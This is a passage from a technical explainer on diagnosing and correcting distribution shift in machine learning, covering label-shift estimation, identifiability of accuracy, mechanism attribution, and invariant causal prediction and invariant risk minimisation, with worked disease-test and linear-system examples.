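| Chance of disease after a positive test | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Error of trusting the test | 18% | 27% | 15% | 39% |

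The classifier makes fewer errors under label shift than it did in training, but under conditional shift it makes more errors than labelling every patient healthy, which would be wrong for only 20 percent of them. More unlabelled test results would make the estimate of 55 percent more precise, but they would not help distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict exactly that figure.

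The inputs rule out some explanations. Better detection of the sick cannot account for the rise alone, because even if every sick patient tested positive, the rate of positive tests would only reach 36 percent. But many mixtures of the three shifts fit the inputs. If nothing restricts the new P(Y|X), the error could be anything from 0 percent, if every positive patient is sick and every negative patient is healthy, to 100 percent, if the reverse is true.

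Knowing that the disease causes the test result removes covariate shift as a candidate under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The mechanisms are then the prevalence of the disease and the behaviour of the test, and the covariate shift in the table changes both. Label shift and conditional shift each change only one, so the hypothesis does not favour either over the other.

### When accuracy is identifiable

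In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an analyst who knows the training distribution P(X, Y) and the new P(X) exactly. They show in Proposition 1 that, without further assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the new P(Y|X).

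If the new P(Y|X) is unique, it combines with P(X) to give the joint distribution, which determines the accuracy of any classifier. Suppose instead that two different candidates, P₁(Y|X) and P₂(Y|X), both satisfy the assumptions. Consider the classifier that predicts, for each input x, the label y with the largest difference P₁(y|x) − P₂(y|x). Because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, this difference is never negative, and it is positive wherever the candidates disagree. The classifier is therefore more accurate under P₁ than under P₂, and the data do not determine which accuracy is correct.

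It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes and one feature, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around μ₁ in class 0 and around μ₂ in class 1. Class 0 makes up a share α of the training data. The new inputs are a mixture of the same two bell curves, but the first now has a share β. This looks like label shift, yet covariate shift can produce the same inputs. Let f be the classifier, and let p and p′ be the old and new densities of X. The new error is

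E[(p′(X)/p(X)) · 1{f(X) ≠ Y}] under covariate shift

E[w(Y) · 1{f(X) ≠ Y}] under label shift

where w(0) = β/α, w(1) = (1 − β)/(1 − α), both averages run over the training distribution, and 1{…} equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise. A method that estimates one of these correctly will generally be wrong about the other. (The paper says that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is too strong. If the classes are equally common in training and the classifier divides them halfway between the means, both errors equal the training error, whatever β is. They differ for any other dividing line.)

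Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate a classifier's error on new data. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out training cases below it equals the classifier's error on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is their estimate of the new error. In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it gives only one estimate for a given set of inputs, so in the disease example it could be right under at most one of the three explanations. They acknowledge that their method, like every such method, must fail on some shifts.

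### Estimating label shift from a confusion matrix

If P(X|Y) has stayed the same, unlabelled inputs can be enough. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new label frequencies from the outputs of any fixed classifier, even an inaccurate or biased one. Let Ŷ = f(X) be its prediction, and let P and P′ stand for training and use. The derivation has three steps:

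1. The prediction depends on the label only through the features, and P(X|Y) has not changed, so P′(Ŷ|Y) = P(Ŷ|Y).
2. By the law of total probability, P′(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ|y) P′(y), where the sum runs over the labels y.
3. Writing w(y) = P′(y)/P(y) turns this into P′(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ, y) w(y).

The probabilities P(ŷ, y) form the classifier's confusion matrix C, which comes from labelled training data. The frequencies of the classifier's predictions on the new inputs form the vector μ. The last equation then becomes μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ. Besides label shift, the method assumes that all labels that occur in use also occur in training and that C is invertible. With two classes, C is invertible whenever the classifier predicts "sick" at different rates for sick and healthy patients.

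For the disease test, the equations are

0.18 w(sick) + 0.16 w(healthy) = 0.55

0.02 w(sick) + 0.64 w(healthy) = 0.45

and the solution is w(sick) = 2.5 and w(healthy) = 0.625. Multiplying by the old frequencies of 20 and 80 percent gives 50 percent each. The same weights correct the model: retraining with each sick patient counted 2.5 times and each healthy one 0.625 times makes the training data match the new population.

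Lipton and colleagues motivate the method with a pneumonia classifier. In the training data, 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, and for months the classifier predicts about that rate. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5 percent of patients. The researchers suspect that the true rate is even higher, because pneumonia was rare in the training data. If the classifier detects half of all cases and raises a false alarm for one healthy patient in 2,000, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.0005) / (0.5 − 0.0005), or about 10 percent.

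They prove that the estimate converges to the truth as the data grow, and they bound its error. With n training cases, m new inputs and k classes, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K/σ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where ŵ is the estimate, K is a constant, and σ measures how far C is from having no inverse. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, σ is 0 and the method fails. Even for a perfect classifier σ is only the frequency of the rarest class, so rare classes need more data. With two classes the effect is easy to see, because any error in the measured positive rate is divided by the gap between the positive rates of the sick and the healthy. That gap is 0.7 for the disease test. For the weaker blood marker discussed earlier it is only 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in the positive rate becomes 50 points in the prevalence.

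Under the same assumptions, the label frequencies have changed if and only if the prediction frequencies have. One can therefore test for label shift by comparing predictions, which is much easier than comparing images. But this method assumes that any shift is label shift. If the false positive rate of the disease test had risen to 46.25 percent, the calculation would still give a prevalence of 50 percent when the true figure was 20 percent. It would give an impossible answer only if the share of positive results fell below 20 percent or rose above 90 percent.

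### Letting P(X|Y) change within limits

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) considers three cases, in which only P(Y) changes, only P(X|Y) changes, or both change. In the last two cases, it restricts how P(X|Y) may change. The method reweights or transforms the training data to match the new P(X). Background knowledge of the causes, not the quality of this match, determines which case applies.

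One such restriction is that the change must be a location-scale transformation, which can move and stretch the distribution of the features within each class but not otherwise change its shape. For example, a scanner that adds a constant to every reading meets this restriction. The position and width of each class in the new data then show how P(X|Y) changed, and each class's share of the data shows how P(Y) changed.

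This works only if the classes are still recognisable by their shapes. Suppose both classes are bell curves, and the new inputs form two equally large bell curves in new positions. The left curve could be the healthy group after a small move or the sick group after a large one. The results of the binary disease test have no shape that could identify the classes.

Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, replace the location-scale restriction with labelled data from several source environments. They assume that, for each label, the new P(X|Y) is a mixture of that label's distributions in those environments. A hospital that uses two scanner models would fit this assumption if each model was already in use at one of the training hospitals. They prove that matching the new P(X) then recovers both P(Y) and P(X|Y), provided that no mixture for one label can be built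 from the distributions for the other labels. This condition usually holds with continuous features. A binary test result has too few values to satisfy it, since two source hospitals and two labels already give four distributions.

Both approaches are for anticausal problems. When the features cause the label and P(Y|X) changes, the new inputs contain no information about the new rule. Zhang and colleagues can then offer nothing better than the plain average of the rules from the source environments. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* likewise concludes that one can hardly correct P(Y|X) in a causal problem unless it changed in a specific way, such as random label flipping.

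### Separating the cause from the noise

Schölkopf and colleagues sketch a way to decide whether a cause or its mechanism changed when only the effect is observed. The effect is E = φ(C) + N, where C is the cause, φ is a function that stays the same and N is independent noise. They assume that the distribution of either C or N has changed, but not both. The distribution of E is the distribution of φ(C) convolved with, or blurred by, the distribution of N.

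The first version of the argument uses the Fourier transform, which splits a distribution into waves of different frequencies. It turns a convolution into a product, so the spectrum of E is zero exactly where the spectrum of the cause or of the noise is zero. Suppose φ(C) is spread evenly over an interval of length 2 and the noise over one of length 3. The cause contributes zeros at frequencies 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on, and the noise at 1/3, 2/3, 1 and so on. If the new data still have the zeros at 1/3 and 2/3 but not the one at 1/2, the cause has changed.

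The second version assumes Gaussian noise. The analyst removes as much Gaussian blur from the effect's distribution as possible while still leaving a valid probability distribution, which is the distribution of φ(C). If this distribution is the same as before, the noise changed. The method requires that φ(C) is not a sum of independent parts, because a Gaussian part of the cause would look like noise. In the worst case, the cause is entirely Gaussian. If its variance is 4 and the noise has variance 1, the effect has variance 5. A rise to 7 could mean that the variance of the cause is now 6 or that the variance of the noise is now 3, and the effect's distribution has the same shape in both cases.

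Schölkopf and colleagues call these "rough ideas" and did not test them. Finite samples would make both versions difficult, because an estimated spectrum is never exactly zero, and Gaussian noise removes nearly all the fine detail that the second version has to recover.

### Sparse joint shift

Another way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that most features still relate to the label as before. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, define sparse joint shift as follows. There is a set I of at most m features such that

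P(other features | features in I, Y)

stays the same, while the joint distribution of Y and the features in I may change freely. With m = 0 this is label shift. It also includes covariate shifts that start from only a few features. The analyst does not need to know in advance which features belong to I.

A second disease test shows what this assumption adds. Suppose this test is positive in 80 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy, and its errors are independent of the first test's. In training, it was positive in 24 percent of patients. If only the first test has changed, the second should still be positive in 24 percent. If label shift has raised the prevalence to 50 percent, it should be positive in 45 percent. Under the covariate shift in the table, it should be positive in about 31 percent.

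Suppose that the second test is still positive in 24 percent of patients. The first test may now give more false positives. It could also be that half of the patients are sick, the first test works as before, and the second now detects only 38 percent of the sick. Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of results, including 18.1 percent of patients testing positive twice. Only one test changed in each case, so sparsity with m = 1 does not decide between them. A third test like the second one, if it had not changed, would distinguish them because it would be positive in 24 percent of patients under the first explanation and 45 percent under the second.

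The identifiability theorem of Chen and colleagues generalises this. For any rival set J of at most m features, the features outside both I and J must still distinguish the labels, meaning that their distributions for the different labels are linearly independent (none is a weighted combination of the others). Since I and J can together cover 2m features, the data must have at least 2m + 1 features.

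In a simulation with real COVID-19 data, Chen and colleagues started with a positive rate of 40 percent among both young and old people, then raised it to 50 percent among the young and 80 percent among the old. The age distribution stayed the same while most other features changed their distributions, so someone comparing histograms would have looked for the cause in features other than age. Their method correctly selected age. It estimated that a classifier's accuracy had changed by 16.7 percentage points, when the true change was 15.5. The method of Lipton and colleagues estimated 26.3, and a method that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. The simulation was built to satisfy sparse joint shift, so these results show how well the method can work when that assumption is true.

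The set I does not have to match the mechanism that changed. Suppose an infection raises body temperature, which a cheap thermometer and an accurate one both record. If the cheap thermometer is recalibrated wrongly, only one mechanism changes. But this also changes the relation between the two readings, so the set must contain both.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) looks for the set of features that generated a shift. For each candidate set, it reweights the training data to match the new distribution of those features, then selects the set whose reweighted data come closest to the new data overall. It assumes that a unique smallest set generated the shift. The paper notes that without such assumptions or causal knowledge, infinitely many transformations could have produced the new data.

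### What labels add

With labels from both periods, an analyst can compare the conditional distributions directly. In the disease example, the analyst could check how many of 100 patients who tested positive are actually sick. That share would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between 33, 53 and 82 percent.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, test separately for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). They measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability, taken over the new data. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The divergence of the joint distribution splits in two ways:

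KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

When the prevalence of the disease rises from 20 to 50 percent, the total KL divergence is 0.223. In the first split, KL(X) is 0.092 and KL(Y|X) is 0.131. In the second, KL(Y) accounts for the whole total and KL(X|Y) is zero. Both splits are correct, but only the second uses the actual mechanisms. Labels are therefore enough to determine which conditional distributions changed, but determining which of those are mechanisms requires a causal graph.

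Some uses need labels for every class. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which should include the true label at a fixed rate for each class. Lower scores mean a better fit, and the classifier includes a label if its score is below that class's threshold. The paper constructs two worlds with the same training data and the same new inputs. In the first, a class also occurs among inputs where its scores are higher, so it needs a higher threshold. In the second, the class never occurs among those inputs. Without labels for the new inputs, a rule that is reliable in both worlds must return unnecessarily large sets in the second.

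They work out how many labels would solve the problem. With ten classes, a target rate of 90 percent and overall confidence of 95 percent, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled cases per class before it can set any finite threshold. The total number of labels needed to get every threshold within a small tolerance ε grows in proportion to K log K / ε² for K classes, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. They prove that no procedure with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate in the worst case.

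### Swapping mechanisms

Several mechanisms often change at once, and an analyst may want to know how much each contributed. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) assumes a known causal graph and samples of all variables from both periods. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions is a sum with one term per mechanism, so each term measures that mechanism's contribution. People more often ask about a single variable, such as why average inventory fell, and the contributions to that change do not simply add up.

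The method replaces old mechanisms with new ones and records how the quantity of interest changes. Suppose the prevalence of a disease rises from 20 to 50 percent and a test's false positive rate rises from 20 to 40 percent. The share of positive tests rises 31 points, from 34 to 65 percent. Changing the prevalence first adds 21 points, and then changing the test adds 10. In the reverse order, the test adds 16 points and the prevalence adds 15.

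Neither order is more correct, so Budhathoki and colleagues average over all orders. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let ψ(T) be the quantity of interest when the mechanisms in the set T are new and the rest are old. The contribution of mechanism j is

φⱼ = Σ [ψ(T ∪ {j}) − ψ(T)] / [n · B(n − 1, |T|)]

where the sum runs over all sets T of other mechanisms, n is the number of mechanisms, |T| is the size of T and B(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. In the example, the prevalence contributes (21 + 15)/2 = 18 points and the test contributes (10 + 16)/2 = 13. The contributions always add up to the total change. A mechanism that did not change gets zero, and one that offset the others gets a negative value.

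With finite samples, estimates of an unchanged mechanism differ slightly between the two periods, so it is assigned a small share of the change. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether each variable depends on the period given its direct causes. If it does not, they estimate one mechanism from both samples and attribute none of the change to it.

Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to 1994 US census data to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. The method attributed nearly all of the difference to the mechanism that determines occupation given education. An algorithm found which variables were connected, but the researchers chose the directions of the arrows from their knowledge of the subject.

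*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same averaging to a model's performance. In the example above, the error rate from trusting the disease test rises from 18 to 25 percent. False positives contribute 13 percentage points to this rise and prevalence −6. So the higher prevalence lowers the error rate, even though it is the main reason for the extra positive tests. A mechanism's contribution is zero if it did not change, or if changing it never affects performance, whichever other mechanisms have changed.

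### If the graph is wrong

A wrong graph still produces contributions that add up to the total, and nothing in them indicates the mistake. Suppose the prevalence rises from 20 to 50 percent and nothing else changes, but the analyst draws the arrow from the test result to the disease. The supposed mechanisms are then P(X) and P(Y|X), both of which have changed. The method attributes 12.7 points of the 30-point rise to the test results and 17.3 to a supposed change in how the results affect the disease. With the correct arrow, it attributes all 30 points to the prevalence. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that the data identify the contributions only if they identify the graph.

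Later work has mostly kept this dependence. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) restates the method for a graph it assumes is correct. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) applies it to a graph learned from data, so any error in the learned arrows carries over to the ranking of mechanisms.

Hidden common causes can mislead the method even if every arrow in the graph is right. If severe illness becomes more common but isn't recorded, swapping mechanisms would attribute part of the resulting change to treatment and part to recovery, although neither mechanism changed. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* calls the change in severity an intrinsic shift and calls the two apparent changes observed shifts. Its method uses data from many environments to find pairs of variables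 whose observed mechanisms repeatedly shift together. The paper assumes that intrinsic shifts are independent and sparse, so two mechanisms should rarely shift together unless their variables share a hidden cause. Two environments are not enough, because a single joint shift could be due to chance.

In deployed software, engineers know part of the graph because they built it. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose using this knowledge to trace a shift through a company's systems. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave and sends them promotions. When the ranking of promotions shifts, an analyst first attributes the change to one subsystem, such as the data pipeline, and then to a component within it, such as a faulty parser. If the change was already present in the data entering the pipeline,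 the analyst turns to a graph of the outside world, where a service outage might explain why customers became less active.

That last graph is the least certain, so the proposal includes a "cannot determine" outcome for when the method attributes the change to customer activity itself and not to any of its known causes. The reason could then be an undiscovered software fault or an influence missing from the graph, such as a new product feature. Leest and colleagues have outlined the approach but not yet evaluated it.

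## Tests of invariance across environments

Attributing a shift to a mechanism requires a causal graph, and labelled data from several environments can provide part of one. If the environments change the features but not the way the label arises, at least one way of predicting the label works equally well in all of them. Searching for one therefore gives evidence about what causes the label. The search can also detect shifts, because when a relation that held in every earlier environment fails in a new one, that is a sign that something changed.

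### Why direct causes give an invariant prediction

Let PA be the direct causes of Y, and suppose that environments may change any mechanism except P(Y|PA). In environment e the joint distribution is

P_e(X, Y) = P(Y|PA) × P_e(X₁|PA₁) × … × P_e(Xₙ|PAₙ)

The invariance of P(Y|PA) follows in four steps:

1. Sum over the descendants of Y. Their mechanisms sum to 1 and drop out, as in the proof of where a change can show up.
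2. The remaining features do not depend on Y, so the product of their mechanisms is their joint distribution in environment e.
3. Sum over the remaining features that are not direct causes of Y. This leaves P_e(Y, PA) = P(Y|PA) P_e(PA).
4. Divide by P_e(PA) to get P_e(Y|PA) = P(Y|PA), which is the same for every e.

An environment may make some of Y's direct causes (PA) rarer, change the links among them or alter the effects of Y, but P(Y|PA) stays the same for all values of the causes that occur in both environments. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no environment changes Y's own equation. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls the second assumption modularity.

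Other sets of features have no such guarantee. If an analyst leaves out a direct cause, the prediction averages over its values, and the average can change when those values become more or less common. If the analyst includes an effect of Y, the prediction also depends on the mechanism of that effect, which may differ between environments.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property into a method, invariant causal prediction (ICP). The user supplies labelled data sorted by environment and does not need to know which variables the environments changed. The method has three steps:

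1. For every subset S of the features, including the empty set, test at significance level α whether P(Y|S) is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that belong to all of the subsets kept.

The faster of two proposed tests fits one linear regression to the data from all environments, then compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments. A set of p features has 2ᵖ subsets to test, so larger problems require selecting features first.

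ICP guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature it returns is a direct cause of Y. The true set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. If the test does not reject it, the intersection of the subsets that remain can contain only direct causes. This guarantee depends only on the test of the true set, so ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets. In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, ICP selected a false cause at most about 5 percent of the time, as designed. Each competing method reached error rates of 40 percent or more.

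Peters and colleagues also tried ICP on yeast, with 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. ICP found eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against held-out deletions. Six were correct, whereas guessing would be expected to get 9 percent right. No rival method had more than two correct pairs in its top eight. Eight pairs is a small sample, though, and with a looser criterion for model fit, only nine of 21 pairs were correct.

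An analyst can also create environments without an experiment, by splitting one dataset on a variable that is not an effect of Y. To study who gets a university degree, Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American pupils by their distance from the nearest four-year college. Of 8,192 subsets of features, 1,565 passed the test. Only two features, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree, had a clear effect across all of these subsets.

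### Two features, one cause and one effect

A small linear system shows what ICP can conclude. Let Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise, so that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect, and let X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The table shows the result of predicting Y from each subset of {X₁, X₂} in this baseline environment and in three others that each change one mechanism.

| Prediction of Y from | Baseline | Noise in X₂ has variance 4 | X₁ has variance 4 | Y = 2·X₁ + noise |
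|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (variance of Y) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| X₁ (slope) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X₂ (slope) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X₁ and X₂ (slopes) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |

The slope on X₂ is the covariance of Y and X₂ divided by the variance of X₂. In the baseline this is 2/3. When the noise in X₂ rises to variance 4, the variance of X₂ rises to 6 and the slope falls to 2/6. The slope on X₁ stays at 1, because nothing between X₁ and Y has changed.

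With only these two environments, ICP returns no features, even though {X₁} passes the test. The distribution of Y is also the same in both environments, so the empty set passes too, and the two accepted subsets have no feature in common. Peters and colleagues note that intervening on an effect of Y only rules out that effect as a cause.

Changing X₁ is more informative. Between the baseline and the environment where X₁ has variance 4, the empty set and {X₂} fail the invariance test, while {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass. The intersection of the two passing sets is {X₁}, so ICP identifies the cause. The result is still conservative by design, and the features ICP returns may not be usable as predictors. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) gives examples where they do not form an invariant set.

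### When every subset fails

In the last column, Y's own equation has changed and every row differs from the baseline, so no subset is invariant. ICP again returns nothing, but for the opposite reason. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) explains that the result can be empty either because an intervention on Y makes every subset fail or because no environment changes the predictors, in which case the empty set passes.

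Detecting shifts requires distinguishing these cases. The software package *InvariantCausalPrediction* (Meinshausen, 2019) provides a flag, "modelReject", for the case where even the best subset fits too poorly. The proof of the coverage guarantee also bounds the flag's false alarm rate. Every subset fails only if the true set of causes fails too, and if the assumptions hold, the true set fails with probability at most the chosen threshold.

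If every subset fails the test, Peters and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model's assumptions are wrong. The method then returns an empty list, which contains no false causes, so its guarantee still holds, but it can no longer find true ones. In the yeast study, they made no prediction for a gene unless at least one subset had a p-value above 0.1. They also suggest a weaker test for cases where Y's mechanism may have changed in a few environments. If it changed in at most V environments, the analyst can look for a subset that is invariant across all but V of them. For example, if a prediction rule is the same in nine hospitals out of ten, the tenth is the natural place to look for the change.

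The flag does not prove that Y's equation has changed. Let H be a hidden variable with variance 1, and let Y = 1.5·X₁ + H + noise in both environments, where the noise has variance 0.25. Let X₁ = −0.5·H + noise in the first environment and X₁ = 0.5·H + noise in the second, where the noise has variance 0.75 in both. As before, X₂ = Y + noise in both environments. The slope of Y on X₁ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in the first environment and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 in the second. The recorded variables have exactly the same distributions as in the table's first and last columns, although Y's equation never changed. The flag correctly indicates that a mechanism changed, but no test on X₁, X₂ and Y can determine which one.

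A hidden common cause of a feature and Y can make the invariance test fail even when the hidden cause's influence stays the same. Suppose Y = X₁ + H and X₁ = H + noise, where H has variance 1. If the noise in X₁ rises from variance 1 to 4, the slope of Y on X₁ falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Only the feature's distribution has shifted, but no subset of features passes the test. Peters and colleagues propose a weaker condition, that Y − b·X₁ has the same distribution in every environment for some coefficient b. Here b = 1 satisfies it, because Y − X₁ is H. But the weaker condition can also hold when Y's equation changes. If the equation changes from X₁ + noise to 2·X₁ + noise, b = 1.5 satisfies the condition, since Y − 1.5·X₁ has variance 1.25 both times.

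The flag can also miss a change in Y's equation. According to *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), every subset fails, given enough data, if the environments act directly on Y. This result assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. Suppose the equation changes from Y = X₁ + noise to Y = −X₁ + noise. Y still has variance 2, so the empty set passes, as does {X₂}, and the flag stays off even though the influence of X₁ has reversed. An analyst who already knows that X₁ is the cause would find the reversal by testing {X₁} alone.

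Tests can also miss violations of invariance when samples are small. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) simulated environments that change a hidden direct cause of Y, so that no subset was invariant. With few cases, the tests often failed to reject these subsets, and there were signs that ICP returned false causes more than 5 percent of the time.

### Invariant risk minimisation

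ICP needs features that could plausibly be causes, and the pixels of a photograph don't qualify. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning suitable features together with the predictor. Its motivating example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training photographs stood on grass and most camels on sand. If 80 percent of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 percent in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, which is a reason not to rely on it.

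Let Φ compute features from the input, let w predict the label from those features, and let R_e be the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor from Φ in every environment

For squared error, the constraint means that the average label for each value of Φ(X) is the same in all environments. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

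Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if multiplying every prediction by a common factor would not reduce the loss. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

In the two-feature example, let the prediction be a·X₁ + b·X₂, and let v be the variance of the noise in X₂. The slope is zero when

a² + 2ab + (2 + v)b² = a + 2b

This can hold for both v = 1 and v = 4 only if b = 0, and then a is 0 or 1. Since a = 1 gives the lower loss, IRM predicts Y from X₁ alone. ICP returned nothing from the same two environments because it returns only features that appear in every invariant subset. IRM selects the invariant rule that predicts best, but it has no error guarantee for identifying causes.

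### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The label records whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour disagrees with the label in 10 and 20 percent of cases in the two training environments, and in 90 percent of cases in the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduced this task to two binary features, one for the digit and one for the colour, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). A model from ordinary training predicts from the colour and is wrong on 90 percent of test cases, while one trained with IRM predicts from the digit and is wrong on 25 percent, the same rate as in training.

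They then changed the numbers so that the digit disagrees with the label in 10 percent of cases, and the colour disagrees with it in 20 percent of cases in one training environment and 25 percent in the other. When the relationship between colour and label reverses in the test environment, ordinary training has a loss of 0.28 and the ideal form of IRM has a loss of 0.18. The practical form of IRM, with its penalty enforced exactly, has a loss of 0.38. It relies on colour more than ordinary training does, although colour predicts the label less well than the digit does in both training environments.

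This happens because the ideal constraint compares the average label at every value of the features, while the practical one checks a single number per environment. Some predictors that mix digit and colour satisfy the practical constraint because their errors cancel. Adding environments does not rule them out, because the constraint is linear in the colour's error rate, so a predictor that satisfies it at two rates satisfies it at all of them. The failure was milder in neural networks trained on coloured digits, where IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues also found the exact constraint extremely sensitive to sampling. When they changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point in another version with three environments, the practical form produced a predictor that output zero for every input.

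Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and d others have a relation that varies. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, some combination of the varying features generally has the same best predictor in every training environment. Using that combination reduces the training loss, so IRM selects it. Rosenfeld et al. expect images to have far more varying features than there are environments.

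When the mixture is not linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and all features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is tiny, and it matches the ideal predictor on nearly all training cases. Far from the training data, it behaves like an ordinary model and can be wrong on more than 90 percent of cases if the varying features reverse their relation to the label. The proof shows that such a solution exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training will find it. They extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

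### Repairs and successors

That alternative, V-REx, adds the variance of the losses across environments to the training objective. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe it as more stable in practice than IRM. Their own method belongs to a related family, which looks for model updates that agree across environments. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) lists other successors that match the whole distribution of losses or reweight the training cases. It also describes methods that infer unrecorded environments. *ProME* (2026) goes further and revises the environments while the model learns its features.

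Researchers still use IRM itself. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification and builds training sets in which misleading correlations differ in strength. The paper states that IRM works only if those correlations vary across the training environments while the useful relations stay the same. A better optimiser cannot make up for data that lack this variation.

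Work building on ICP has concentrated on making search and testing more efficient. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses optimisation techniques to search for invariant predictors. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) uses probability to model which features are invariant. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) extends invariance from averages to quantiles, which matters for detecting shifts because the spread of outcomes can change while their average stays the same.

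### The right invariance depends on the graph

ICP and IRM both look for a stable distribution of the label given features, but in an anticausal problem the stable distribution may be that of the features given the label. Suppose two hospitals use the disease test from the label shift example, and 20 percent of patients are sick in one and 50 percent in the other. P(X|Y) is identical in the two hospitals, but ICP rejects every subset of features. It rejects the empty set because the prevalence differs, and the test result because P(Y|X) differs.

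ICP correctly indicates that Y's mechanism has changed, since in this graph that mechanism is the prevalence. But an analyst who relied on this result alone might discard a test that works equally well in both hospitals. It is more useful to reverse the conditioning and check whether the test result depends on the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. If it doesn't, the label-shift correction of Lipton and colleagues applies.

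In a purely anticausal problem no feature is a cause of Y, so a predictor restricted to direct causes must ignore every feature. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) calls this predictor vacuous and develops a different notion of invariance for such problems. A stable effect of the label can still predict it well if P(Y) stays the same. IRM can therefore succeed in the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, where the label generates both digit and colour and each label has probability one half. With the original error rate of 25 percent, the digit predicts either label correctly 75 percent of the time. If one label made up 80 percent of cases in a new environment, a digit indicating that label would be right 92 percent of the time. P(Y|digit) would no longer be invariant, and IRM's constraint would penalize reliance on the digit as well as the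 colour.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes keeping the average prediction for each true label the same across environments, which reverses IRM's conditioning. On one version of Colored MNIST, this method had a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 with the same optimiser and 0.73 for ordinary training. A reference model that ignored colour had a test loss of 0.24.

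The reversed condition, a stable P(X|Y), fails in causal problems. In the two-feature example, raising the variance of X₁ from 1 to 4 changes the slope of X₁ on Y from 0.5 to 0.8, while the slope of Y on X₁ stays at 1. A method that required the reversed condition would therefore reject the one feature that causes Y. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what is known about the full set of environments.

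### Ignoring a shift and detecting one

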